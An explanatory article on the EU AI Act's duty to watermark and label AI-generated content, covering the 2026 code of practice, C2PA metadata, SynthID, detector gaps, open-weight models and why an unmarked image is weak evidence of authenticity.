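Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them as artificial. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Article 50(4) separately requires those who use such systems to label deepfakes visibly.

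The rules apply from 2 August 2026, but systems on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) attributes the later date to the AI Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the Act. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

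The code of practice, published in June 2026, translates the duty into technical measures. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. For images, audio and video, the code requires two layers: digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says that only C2PA fits the code's description of the metadata. OpenAI, which has signed the code, lists both layers for images but only the SynthID watermark for audio, possibly because the transition period was still running.

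Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone. It doesn't require a watermark for text under 200 tokens. A signatory whose system transforms a marked file must also keep the existing metadata marks where technically feasible. Signatories must offer the public a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge, and delete each uploaded file as soon as the check ends. They may restrict the detection of text watermarks to verified experts because it is less reliable.

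IPTC argues that no current technology is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable at once. Interoperability is the most obvious gap, and the code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to close it. They can, for example, set up a shared detector or put a publicly readable signpost in each file that identifies the right detector.

### One company, one detector

Until then, a journalist with an unfamiliar picture may have to try each company's detector in turn. OpenAI's tool checks only for OpenAI's signals, so a negative result doesn't rule out that a Google model made the picture.

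Anyone can verify a C2PA signature with the public key, but SynthID's decoder is secret. Gowal and colleagues explain that publishing a decoder would make the watermark easier to attack. As a result, outsiders can't measure the full system's error rates. They also have to trust Google's answer when Google has an interest in the result, such as whether a damaging fake came from its own generator.

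One possible solution is to put a digital signature in the watermark, so that anyone could verify it. The watermark would need a larger payload, since a common type of signature takes 512 bits, nearly four times what SynthID-O carries. An operator can also store a numerical fingerprint of every output in a database and look for a match later. That would help expose a false mark on a genuine photograph, because the photograph would have no match. But false matches become more common as the database grows, so the operator would eventually have to delete old fingerprints.

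### Unmarked is not authentic

Open-weight generators are the largest gap in verification. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out a watermarking step that runs after generation, like SynthID, as easily as they can leave out a safety checker. Other methods build the watermark into the generator, but then different models tend to need different detectors.

The law doesn't fully close the gap either. The European Commission (2026) notes that the marking duty applies to providers of AI systems, not to providers of models, although model providers can sign the code. Black Forest Labs, which makes the open-weight FLUX models, has signed. Tencent and Alibaba, whose open-weight generators also appear in the RevGen tests, are not on the Commission's list. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that specialises in video, asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models in its comments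 on the code's second draft.

A missing watermark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose half of 1,000 disputed pictures are generated, 60% of the generated ones come from services that add watermarks, and the detector finds 90% of those watermarks after the pictures have circulated online. It will flag 270 pictures. Of the 730 it doesn't flag, 230 are generated, so a negative result only lowers the probability that a picture is generated from 50% to about 32%.

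Wider adoption would make a missing mark more informative. If 95% of the generated pictures came from marking services and the detector found 99% of the marks, only about 6% of the unflagged pictures would be fake. But people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark, so the most harmful fakes may be the least likely to carry one. To establish that a photograph is genuine, a newspaper needs positive evidence, such as a signed record from the camera or a witness who was there.
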